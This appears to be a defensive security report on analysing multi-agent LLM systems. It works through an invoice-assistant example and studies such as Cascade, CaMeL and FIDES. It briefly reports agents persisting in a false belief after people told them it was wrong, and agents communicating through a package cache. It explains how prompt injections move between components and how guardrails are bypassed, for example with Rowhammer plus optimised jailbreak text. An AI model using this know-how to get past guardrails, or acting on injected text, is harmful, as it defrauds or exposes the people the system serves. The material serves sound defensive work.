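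One attack in the survey spreads false information by adding documents to a retrieval store, which requires write access. In many companies, only administrators have that access. But a flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software, let an ordinary user's question change the database. An attacker who combines the two needs only permission to ask questions. Another attack copies a secret model, but the attacker first has to know the model's internal layout. Measurements of how hard the hardware is working can reveal that layout, and the attacker can then copy the model by questioning it repeatedly.

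*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) works through a longer chain, an example system with three protections against harmful requests. A program rewords each request, which tends to break up carefully crafted text. A guardrail, a second model trained to recognise unsafe requests, blocks those it detects. The main model is also trained to refuse them.

The attacker first crashes the rewording program through an ordinary software flaw. Because rewording is optional, the system carries on without it. The attacker then changes a few bits in the guardrail's memory with Rowhammer, a technique that rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row of memory to disturb the neighbouring rows. The guardrail and the main model hold separate copies of the request, so the guardrail examines and approves an altered version while the main model receives the original. The original ends in text the attacker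 has optimised to overcome the main model's refusals.

As in image scaling, the checking component gives a reasonable answer about something the next component never receives.

The researchers calculated the paper's overall success rates of 57% to 77% by multiplying the rates for three steps, without running the whole chain. They took the chance of changing the bits, 97.3% or 99.3%, from earlier studies and measured the other two rates themselves. The changed memory fooled the guardrail 72% to 94% of the time on 50 harmful prompts, and the optimised text overcame the main model 82% of the time. For example, 0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 gives 75%.

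That calculation omits the chances of crashing the rewording program and of getting the attacker's software onto the same physical machine as the guardrail, which Rowhammer requires. If each of those steps worked half the time, 75% would become 19%. Optimising the text also took an average of two hours per prompt on four graphics processors and required access to a model's parameters, although text made for a public model sometimes works on a private one.

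*Cascade* is therefore good evidence that such a chain is conceivable, but it can't be relied on for how often the chain would succeed. The lesson about preconditions doesn't depend on that success rate.

### When the rest of the system absorbs an attack

A failed component test can also be misleading, because the rest of the system may block the attack. Banerjee and colleagues argue that systems with several components block many attacks that work on one model, since a rewording program may spoil a crafted prompt and a fact-checker may catch a false answer. They reason from how the systems work and do not measure the effect, but researchers on autonomous driving have measured it.

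A self-driving car's camera software typically works in stages. A detector finds objects in each video frame, a tracker links the detections from one frame to the next, and a planner decides how to drive. Many papers describe stickers or patterns that make a detector miss a stop sign or another car. But trackers are designed to tolerate detector mistakes, so they usually keep an object for a while after it disappears from view and accept a new one only after several sightings.

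Suppose a tracker drops an object only after 60 missed frames in a row, which is two seconds of video at 30 frames per second. If an attack hides the object in 90% of frames, independently each time, the chance that it hides the object in all of a given 60 consecutive frames is about 0.2%. At 98% per frame, the chance is only about 30%. An attack that succeeds in most frames when the detector is tested alone may therefore not change what the car does.

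Jia and colleagues found in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2020) that an attack on the detector needed a success rate above 98% to affect the tracking results, and that no attack at the time achieved this.

They then designed an attack for the tracker. For a frame or so, it makes the detector report an object slightly to one side of its real position, but close enough for the tracker to match it to the same object. The tracker calculates that the object is moving that way and, because it is designed to tolerate missing frames, keeps predicting the movement after the attack stops. The same tolerance had helped it withstand the earlier attacks. With an average of three attacked frames, the new attack succeeded almost every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks aimed only at the detector.

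Wang, Luo and colleagues extended the question to the whole car in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They tested whether well-known methods for hiding stop signs from a detector would make a simulated car drive past the sign, and none of them did.

The timing of the failure matters as much as its frequency. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 37.5 metres to stop, so hiding the sign when it is 10 metres away is useless if the car has already begun braking. Earlier attackers optimised their patterns for a mix of sign sizes that didn't match what a camera sees as a car approaches, and they ignored how the car moves. Correcting both raised the rate of violations by around 70 percentage points.

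In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on commercial cars. Some worked every time on a particular function of a particular car, but overall success was much lower than the academic papers suggested. A likely reason is that many cars remember a sign they have seen until they pass it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must fool the detector throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign may need to fool it only briefly.

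A language-model system can absorb errors in a similar way if later components compare several pieces of evidence, but many systems don't do this. The invoice assistant's planner may make a bank transfer based on one report, without the 30 new frames a second that help a driving system correct errors. The driving results are a reason to measure the effect on the whole system before calling a component's weakness dangerous, but they don't justify leaving it unfixed. In both earlier studies, the researchers found a stronger attack once they knew how the rest of the system behaved.

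### What a component test establishes

A result for one component sometimes holds for the whole system. For example, the code that allows payments only to approved accounts checks every possible input, so it works even if an attacker controls the planner completely, as long as the company has no other way to send money. It does not protect against someone who adds a false account to the list.

A component test can also rule out a weak part before anyone builds a system around it. If the mail reader obeys half of the hostile e-mails in a test, the company has learned something useful with little effort, even if the other components would have stopped most of the damage. But a later change to the mail reader could make the planner's test obsolete, because the planner would then receive different reports.

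Component tests are most useful after something has gone wrong. A system-level analysis can show that the assistant paid a false account, but the company still needs to know what to repair. If it has kept the messages between components, an engineer can rerun each component on its original input. A mail reader that left out the sender's address needs a better report format, and a planner that didn't act on a clear warning needs different instructions or training. One rerun isn't enough, because language models don't always give the same answer. A component that fails 5% of the time would have to be run about 60 times for a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once.

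If every component works correctly when the engineer reruns its part, the fault probably lies between them. In the "checked" example, the reader and the planner would both pass again, and the engineer would have to compare how each one used the word. In the chain from *Cascade*, the guardrail would probably block the attacker's original request if it received it. That would point to the memory that held the request, and the company could avoid spending months retraining a guardrail that had handled its input correctly.

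## How is the security of a whole system analysed?

A system-level analysis starts with the harm that the owner wants to prevent and works back to the data that could cause it, whereas a component test starts with one part and tries inputs on it. For the invoice assistant, the analysis starts with money going to the wrong account rather than with the mail reader.

Methods differ in name and emphasis, but a full analysis goes roughly in this order:

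1. State the losses to prevent.
2. Map the components, channels, stores and permissions.
3. Mark the trust boundaries.
4. Trace where data that an outsider controls can reach.
5. List the paths from that data to harmful actions.
6. Attack the assembled system.
7. Measure the final effect.
8. Repeat after changes.

The first five steps need only documents, access records and people who know the system, so a company can do much of the work before it builds anything.

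### Losses, components and permissions

The company might want to prevent three losses: payments to the wrong recipient, leaks of a supplier's confidential prices, and genuine invoices going unpaid. It should write down all three at the start, because a safeguard against one can make another worse. For example, a program that blocks every slightly odd payment protects the company's money but leaves more suppliers waiting to be paid.

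The map shows the assistant's seven channels, including the slow one from the logs of finished cases to the next mail reader's training. It also needs to show what each component can read, write and do, and whose credentials it uses. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, uses the Salesloft Drift incident to show why credentials matter. Intruders used credentials found in one compromised environment to steal OAuth tokens, which let one program act on an account in another without a password. The tokens gave them access to further systems, so the chatbot's access mattered more than anything a stranger could have typed into it. Van Tuyl says most of the risk he finds in companies' AI systems comes from such familiar mistakes. He gives no count, and his employer, SpecterOps, sells security testing of such systems.

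Asking about permissions often reveals a data store that the first sketch left out. One example is the list of approved accounts, which ordinary code checks before each payment. The analyst has to find out who can write to this list. If the planner can add an account after reading a supplier's letter, an outsider could use such a letter to change the list.

Similarly, a check at a trust boundary protects the system only while the checked item is unchanged. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, describes such a failure at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Anyone could edit an existing post without logging in, so a post could become hostile after somebody had vetted it. The invoice assistant has the same weakness if suppliers can replace a document after the intake check.

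### Three paths to a payment, and a slower fourth

To trace an outsider's influence, analysts use taint analysis. They mark everything an outsider can write, then everything a component produces after reading marked data, and continue until there is nothing new to mark. They can often show that part of an ordinary program's output didn't depend on the marked input, but they usually can't show this for a language model, so they have to treat all of its output as marked.

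In the invoice assistant, the marks soon cover the reports, summaries, search results and payment instructions. They are correct but not very helpful because, unlike the list of paths, they don't show where to intervene.

| Path from an outsider to a payment | If the reader can't save summaries |
|---|---|
| E-mail → mail reader → planner → payment agent | Remains |
| E-mail → mail reader → document store → planner → payment agent | Closed |
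| Supplier document → document store → planner → payment agent | Remains |
| E-mail → mail reader → case log → next mail reader → planner → payment agent | Remains |

The first three paths run in production. Removing the reader's permission to save summaries closes one of them. Cutting the planner off from the store would leave only one open, but the planner would lose the supplier records it needs. All three paths cross the channel from the planner to the payment agent, so a sound check there covers them all.

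Checking the account number stops payments to strangers, but an approved supplier could still send an inflated invoice. A sound check must therefore also compare the amount with an order that the company placed itself. A competitor who is also a supplier could hide an instruction to put a rival's price in the payment reference. The price would then leak even if the account and amount were right, unless the reference could contain only an invoice number. No check on outgoing payments prevents the third loss, because there is nothing to check if the planner never orders the payment.

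Information can also leak through outputs that seem to reveal very little. nccdavid describes an application that tells users only whether a joke is funny. An attacker who can steer the model could ask it yes-or-no questions about its hidden instructions and read the answers from "funny" and "unfunny". Similarly, a supplier who sees only whether the company paid on Monday or Friday can get one yes-or-no answer per invoice, if the planner follows the supplier's instructions. Thirteen answers are enough to identify any whole-euro price up to €8,191.

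A map of only the production system omits the fourth path, which runs through training and may take months. For this reason, the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a report for the US Air Force, includes retraining after deployment as part of a system's attack surface. The payment check covers this path too, since the new reader's reports also go through the planner. But the check wouldn't help if the new reader had learned to ignore a certain supplier's invoices.

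### Attacking the assembled system

The testers now need a complete copy of the assistant, connected to a test bank that moves no real money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends starting with few agents and few possible actions, then making the test more realistic as the results justify it.

In the first kind of attack, the testers have only the stranger's access, which is an e-mail account and a way to submit documents, but they should still know how the system works. nccdavid advises giving them the model's starting instructions, the expected data formats and documentation of the systems on either side of the model. Models are slow and inconsistent, so testers who have to guess these things waste much of the time the company is paying for. For some exotic attacks, nccdavid considers interviewing the system's architect a better use of money than attempting the attack.

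In the second kind, the testers assume that the attacker has already taken over a component. They might replace the mail reader with a program that sends the planner whatever they like. If even this program can't get a false account paid, that is stronger evidence than a thousand failed e-mails, because it no longer matters how clever a hostile e-mail is, at least for that loss.

The same idea helps with backdoors. The National Academies consider it intractable to test every possible trigger. For backdoors meant to degrade performance, they suggest simulating one that makes the model fail and checking whether the monitoring software detects the failure. Testers can also introduce faults between components. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists missing sub-agents, corrupted intermediate results, late replies and conflicting tool outputs, and recommends measuring whether the system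 contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

If a clerk approves large payments, the clerk is part of the system and needs testing too. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) contains an example similar to the invoice assistant, in which a poisoned memory leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment meets company policy, and a finance employee approves the fraud. A company can test for this by slipping known bad cases into the approval queue and comparing how many the clerks catch on a normal working day with how many they catch when they have plenty of time.

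### Measuring the final effect

Suppose the testers send 300 hostile e-mails. The reader writes a false report in 90 cases, the planner orders a false payment in 24, and three of those orders reach the test bank. The attack success rate for the whole system is 1%, though a test of the reader alone would have given 30%. The intermediate counts are still useful because they show how much each stage contributes. With only three successes, the true rate for such e-mails could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 3%.

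Repeating an attack also matters, because the same attack may fail once and succeed the next time. Van Tuyl recommends trying an attack several times and carefully recording the conditions in which it worked. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and an 88% chance in twenty. But repeats reveal little about attacks that nobody has tried. If the 300 e-mails are 15 messages sent 20 times each, they are much weaker evidence about future attacks than 300 different messages would be.

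The test has to last long enough to also cover the slow paths. The testers could send a hostile e-mail in the first week, a genuine invoice from the same supplier in the third, and another invoice after the company has trained a new reader. A test that stops once the assistant has processed the first e-mail would miss anything that stays in the store or the log and takes effect later.

A new tool, permission, model version or supplier connection can make these results obsolete. The company can then update the map, retrace the paths and rerun only the attacks that cross a changed part. Some changes happen outside the company, as when GitHub changed how its cache deleted old files a month before Cline added its issue agent.

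The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes an automated tool that repeats part of this analysis whenever developers change the code, because a written analysis goes out of date almost at once. Such a tool is likely to find a new permission in a configuration file, but less likely to find a shared folder that an employee set up by hand.

The table compares this work with component tests, which can all pass even when the whole system is insecure.

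| | Component test | System-level analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One part by itself | The assembled system, with its channels, stores, permissions, people and effects |
| Attacker | A tester who chooses the part's inputs | An outsider with realistic access, or one who already controls a part |
| Measure | How often the part responds wrongly | How often an attack ends in a stated loss |
| Blind spots | Unusual messages from neighbours, combined permissions, delayed effects | Channels missing from the map, untested paths, other companies' parts |

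### Data flows, attack graphs and control actions

Three established methods cover parts of this procedure in more detail.

Data-flow threat modelling corresponds roughly to the mapping and tracing steps. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, analysts usually divide a system into components, find the trust boundaries and go through a checklist at each boundary. The usual checklist is STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. This method makes it hard for analysts to skip a boundary, but they may list a false report as a threat at one boundary and an improper payment at another without noticing that the first can cause the second.

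*MAESTRO*, a method for systems with several agents, is meant to correct this. Analysts examine each layer of the architecture and then look for threats that cross layers. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) uses this method to apply a general catalogue of agent threats to systems where several agents work together.

An attack graph adds order and preconditions. Each point in the graph is something the attacker has achieved, and each arrow is a step that becomes possible once certain conditions hold. To cause a false payment, the attacker needs hostile text to reach the planner and an account on the approved list. The text can arrive by any of the three production paths. The account might get onto the list through a forged letter, a dishonest clerk or an ordinary application to become a supplier. The graph shows that closing every way onto the list would stop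 this theft even if all three paths for the text stayed open.

Attack graphs are also good at showing when a harmless permission becomes dangerous. The Cline agent's ability to write to a build cache posed little risk until a stranger could control the agent. But the method was developed for conventional software flaws, which a computer either has or doesn't, whereas a model's susceptibility to manipulative text is a matter of degree. An analyst can assume that manipulation always succeeds, which is safe but leaves many attack paths open in the graph. The alternative is to assign a probability based on tests, which may be wrong for the next attack.

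STPA-Sec starts with how a system is controlled instead of with its data. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the underlying method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to find causes of accidents, and William Young and Leveson adapted it to security. Analysts draw which parts of a system give orders and what feedback they receive, then consider four ways each order could lead to a loss.

An order to pay can go wrong in four ways. The first is giving it when it should not be given, such as when the account is false. The second is failing to give it when a genuine invoice is due. The third is giving it at the wrong time, for example before somebody has confirmed a new account by telephone. The fourth is letting it run too long or stop too soon, as when a monthly payment continues after the contract ends. The analysts then look for circumstances that could produce each case, including an attacker's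 interference, and write a rule the system must enforce.

STPA-Sec catches losses that a search for hostile data can miss. For example, if the planner misunderstands the mail reader's "checked" mark, it will have a false picture of the situation and give a wrong command. This can happen without any component breaking or any message containing an instruction. STPA-Sec also covers unpaid invoices, which a list of paths to a payment leaves out. However, it doesn't give probabilities, and its results depend on the analysts drawing the controls correctly.

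### Guidance on connected agents

In December 2025, OWASP, a volunteer community that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of ten risks for AI agents. Two of them, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, concern connections most directly. The other eight are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, misplaced human trust and rogue agents.

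Sotiropoulos gives an example of each. In the first, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description, and other agents send it privileged instructions. In the second, a security agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, and other agents act on the alarm and shut down parts of the network. SC Media reports that OWASP's warning signs for cascading failures include rapid spread and spread between customers.

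Authenticating the sender would stop the fake agent but not an attack through the invoice assistant's first path, where the mail reader itself sends the false report.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these risks are not theoretical. They name an incident for six of the ten, such as EchoLeak, but none for insecure communication or cascading failures. According to OWASP (2025), the list reflects input from more than 100 people, but neither announcement gives frequencies, so a risk's place on the list doesn't measure how likely it is. The list is a useful reminder during the fifth step, but going through it item by item wouldn't reveal that three paths share a channel.

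NIST, the US standards institute, has focused more on defining terms and classifying attacks than on setting out a procedure for analysis. Analysts can apply its definition of an attack surface at every level of the map, and its taxonomy covers the kind of access the stranger has. Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, also served on the review board for the OWASP list. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper on sets of security controls for AI, with separate cases for single and multiple agents.

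*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) deals with agents that meet across organisations. It distinguishes three situations by the rules that the agents have in common:

| Situation | Basis for trust | What a company can analyse |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | It knows where each agent came from | The whole system |
| Several organisations share rules | An agreement or a platform | Its own part, and the rest through joint tests |
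| Agents meet in the open with no common rules | Verification, or none | Its own part, with every other agent treated as hostile |

Companies can easily put a system in the wrong row. The invoice assistant seems to belong in the first row, but if a supplier's agent writes invoices and adjusts them according to which ones get paid, the two agents form a larger system that neither company governs.

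The framework lists possible controls for each kind of failure, and the organisation chooses among them according to the potential harm. It includes no experiments, but the Gradient Institute did talk to companies. It had not yet seen one deliberately connect agents across different business functions through explicit protocols. Where companies used several agents in customer services, one agent usually handed the entire case to the next, and often only one was active at a time. Many present systems may therefore be small enough to map by hand, although office assistants that share documents and calendars can become connected without anyone planning it.

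### Too many paths

Suppose ten components can all send data to one another, outsiders can directly reach only one of them, and only one other can make payments. There are 109,601 routes from the exposed component to the one that makes payments that don't visit any component twice. Nobody can test them all, but the system has only 90 one-way channels. A program can examine each channel once to find what an outsider's data can reach, and can also find the smallest set of channels that would need to be blocked to cut every route. Testers can then concentrate on the channels that many routes share and the actions that would do the most harm.

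A list of single routes also misses attacks that need two at once. For example, a note saying that a supplier's latest letter has the right bank details is harmless until the planner retrieves it together with a forged letter. Testers have to deliberately combine items from different routes, and the number of combinations grows even faster than the number of routes.

Analysis also takes more work because agents' behaviour varies. Agents respond to one another, and a test can end differently each time even when it starts from exactly the same state. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that testers simplify their simulations to reduce this work, so the system they test differs widely from the one in use. Traditional risk assessment also relies on a full list of what a system will do. No such list exists for a general-purpose agent, and many projects stay at the experimental stage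 because nobody will approve them. Restricting an agent to a few actions makes the analysis possible but makes the agent less useful.

### Parts and channels missing from the map

A company usually can't inspect a supplier's agent or copy it into a test environment. The best remedy is a joint test in which each organisation brings its own agents. If that isn't possible, the company can build imitations of the supplier's agents, but the results are only as good as its guesses about how those agents behave. To check whether a harmful action could happen within its own system, the company can do better by assuming that the supplier's agent will send the worst possible message, which requires no knowledge of how that agent works.

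Channels missing from the map of a system are harder to deal with. The agents that exchanged messages through OpenAI's package cache in July 2026 used a connection meant to deliver software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports a less dramatic case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The false belief had spread through a folder, so a map of the messages alone wouldn't have explained it.

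Agents can also add channels while they are running, which makes any earlier map of the system out of date. In a demonstration by Zenity Labs, hidden instructions made an OpenClaw agent set up a Telegram connection through which the attacker could then send it messages.

An analyst can look for such channels by recording all traffic and comparing it with the map, but this finds only connections used during the recording. Trying to connect components that should be separate can also find unused channels, as Wu and colleagues did when they read one container's contents from another. This method finds channels only where the tester thinks to look.

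## Which defences work across a whole system, and what do they cost?

Some defences, such as a filter that catches 99% of hostile e-mails, make an attack less likely to succeed. Others, such as a payment program that can only pay accounts on an approved list, rule out certain outcomes whatever the attacker writes. Both kinds are useful, but only the second lets an engineer say anything definite about what happens after one component has failed.

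### Filters and checks on messages

A company can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, warn it about them in its starting instructions, or screen its inputs with a classifier. These measures fit into existing products and usually leave the assistant about as useful as before. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have defeated many of these defences by adapting to them.

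A checker can also read the messages between agents. LlamaFirewall, for example, checks whether each call to an agent is related to the user's original goal and likely to further it. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) got attacks past such checks even when advanced models did the checking.

Jha and colleagues argue that a better checker wouldn't solve the problem, because the safety and functionality of these systems fundamentally conflict. The fake error message from the earlier hijacking experiments illustrates this. People want an orchestrator that looks for another way when a file won't open, and running the file did seem to further the user's goal of seeing its contents. A checker strict enough to forbid that step would also forbid many legitimate workarounds. Jha and colleagues add that definitions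 of "alignment" are brittle and that the checker has only part of the context.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes ControlValve, a defence that sets in advance which agents may call which others. Using only trusted information, a model draws up a graph of permitted calls and writes rules for each link. Ordinary code then checks every call against the graph, and a second model judges whether the call obeys the rules for that link. The graph check is strict, but the rule check depends on a model's judgement, and a rule that is too loose at the start leaves a gap for the whole task. A false payment can also follow a permitted route, because the invoice assistant needs the route from the mail reader through the planner to the payment agent for its ordinary work.

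### Permissions and design patterns

The simplest firm limit is to restrict which tools each component can use. Without a payment tool, the mail reader can't pay anyone, but its reports can still mislead the planner.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six ways to build an agent that comes close to this.

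| Pattern | How it limits hostile text | What it leaves open or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't react to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | Hostile text can change the content of an action, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | A document can falsify the answer about itself |
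| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles outside text only through placeholders, and a model without tools reads it | Hostile text can falsify what a placeholder contains |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before any outside data comes in | Hostile text can change the data the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The request can still influence earlier steps |

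One of their examples is an agent that searches for the month's invoices and e-mails them to the accounts department. In a careless design, instructions hidden in a hostile file could make the agent send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, an isolated model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file is wrongly counted as an invoice. That does little harm if the agent only forwards invoices, but the risk is much more serious if it pays them.

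Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Their design patterns work by making agents less general.

### Tracking where data came from

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, attaches labels to every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (the set of people who may read the data). If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

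- *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted.
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and its details come from trusted data. Another lets data leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Applied naively, the first rule soon stops an agent from working, because one untrusted e-mail makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planner, which receives only a variable name that it can pass to a tool. If the planner needs a fact from the text, it can query a quarantined model, which has no tools, and restrict the reply to yes or no. A company might accept such a reply where it would not accept free text, because one bit cannot contain an instruction.

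CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) goes further by having a planning model write the whole task as a program, using only the user's request, which an interpreter then runs. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and a policy function uses that record to allow or deny every tool call. If something unexpected happens, CaMeL's program can only follow branches it already contains. A FIDES planner can open a variable and change its plan, but it can then no longer take certain actions.

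### One hostile e-mail, step by step

Suppose the company rebuilds the invoice assistant this way. A stranger posing as the supplier Hartmann sends a bill for €9,800 on order 5512, with a new bank account. The bill contains a hidden instruction for the software to pay at once and to put a rival supplier's price in the payment reference.

1. The mail software labels the message as untrusted, and everything derived from it keeps that label.
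2. The planner fixed its steps before the message arrived and sees only a placeholder. The hidden sentence can't add a step.
3. The mail reader reads the message and may be completely fooled. It has no tools, though, and can return only a supplier number, an order number, an amount and an account number. There is no field in which to claim that somebody confirmed the account.
4. Ordinary code looks up order 5512 in the company's own records. If the amount matches, the code accepts it as trusted. If it doesn't, the case goes to a clerk.
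5. The payment rule requires an account from a trusted source. The account in the e-mail fails, so the program uses the one on the approved list.
6. Company staff and the rival may read the rival's price. Company staff and Hartmann may read Hartmann's invoice number. Only the staff are in both sets, so no text that combines the two can go out in a payment reference.
7. The document store keeps the label with the summary, so a search in March still returns it as an outsider's claim.

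The stranger's account receives no money, even though the mail reader accepted the whole e-mail as true. The attack can still add a case to the clerk's queue, and a few thousand such e-mails would delay honest suppliers.

Step 4 is delicate because it treats an untrusted value as trusted, which is called endorsement. The assistant can't avoid this, because outsiders write the bills it pays. The design's safety now depends largely on that comparison and on the approved list.

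### Protecting each agent separately

Step 5 works only if the account number still has its label when it reaches the payment agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which every agent uses CaMeL but the agents don't pass labels to one another.

In the researchers' test, a user asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One sub-agent read the database and another sent messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to e-mail the data to an outside address. The orchestrator's planning model never received this text, as intended. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The messaging agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that e-mailed the applicants'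 details to the outside address.

All three agents had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if a system has at least two agents and one untrusted source, and agents can use one result in the next request, some task will let outside data change the system's plan.

Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits every call between agents into an instruction, which may not depend on anything a tool returned, and variables, which carry the values from tools. The variables keep their labels, and the receiving agent's planner can use them but not read them. The interpreter enforces the separation.

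They tested it on a modified version of AgentDojo, in which they divided each set of tools among several sub-agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. Each percentage in the table comes from 949 attacked tasks.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
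| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks, and every attack that still succeeded exploited the gap between agents. The benchmark probably understates this gap, because its attacks weren't designed to target it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without the defence, so the test can't show whether the defence helps that model.

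The experiment also tested only whether an attacker could add steps to a plan, not whether a false value could pass through it, because the researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies on data. Their guarantee applies only to agents arranged in a tree without shared memory, so it doesn't cover the invoice assistant's document store or training log.

### Several partial measures together

Many companies will combine ordinary measures instead of rebuilding their agents. A September 2026 preprint by a single author tested this on one system of six agents, using 14 routes of attack. With only warnings in the agents' instructions, two-thirds of the agents overstepped their role in at least one way. Four measures together cut the overall success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%:

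| Measure | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 91% fewer injections between agents |
| Cleaning inputs and outputs at each agent's boundary | 78% fewer indirect injections |
| Tools restricted by role | No agent gained another's powers |
| Monitoring for unusual communication | Caught 84% of cascading attempts |

Only the restriction on tools eliminated its whole category of attacks, as one would expect from a firm limit. The other defences made attacks rarer, which helps less against an attacker who keeps trying. This is one author's result on one system, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the exact figures.

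### Tasks that no longer get done

The largest measured drawback is that the agent can't finish some tasks. Costa and colleagues compared three agents based on GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The percentages are the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack, and the averages weight the four areas equally.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
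| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES with label rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

The last column leaves out cases that the researchers considered harmless or wrongly scored. With its rules switched off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, so hiding text from the planner was not enough when the planner could still access it.

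Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. Its completion rate is still about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, narrowed the gap by handling variables better, but some of the losses are deliberate. The rules exist to stop the agent from following instructions it reads in a file, but many of the banking tasks require this, as does legitimate work such as paying invoices.

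Estimates of how well CaMeL performs ordinary tasks vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In tests for *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Those tests used an adapted version of CaMeL, and researchers rarely tune a competitor's system as carefully as their own. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes, so a good score without those checks is weak evidence of how the fully protected system performs.

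Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without the checks on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it further, by 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Most of the failures came from having to write the program before seeing any data. In some, a sub-agent couldn't find figures for the requested dates and returned figures for other dates. The orchestrator's program continued because hiding outside text from a planner also hides any legitimate warnings in that text.

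### Approvals, money and cooperation

Kolluri and colleagues think the usual comparison is unfair to the strict designs, because it credits an unprotected agent with tasks that a careful company would let it finish only with a person approving each risky step. They therefore counted the approvals each agent needed. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent needed about 48 across the tasks it completed, the same agent with label rules needed about 32, and FIDES needed about 19. Completion rates were similar.

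They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the rules and tries to avoid steps that would need approval. It finished 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a whole document, so an e-mail with a ten-item to-do list needs one approval instead of ten.

Fewer prompts should help, since people who see too many start approving them without reading. But the single approval now covers more, so somebody who skims the list and misses a hostile eleventh item makes that item trusted too. The benchmark can't measure this risk because it assumes that people always decide correctly.

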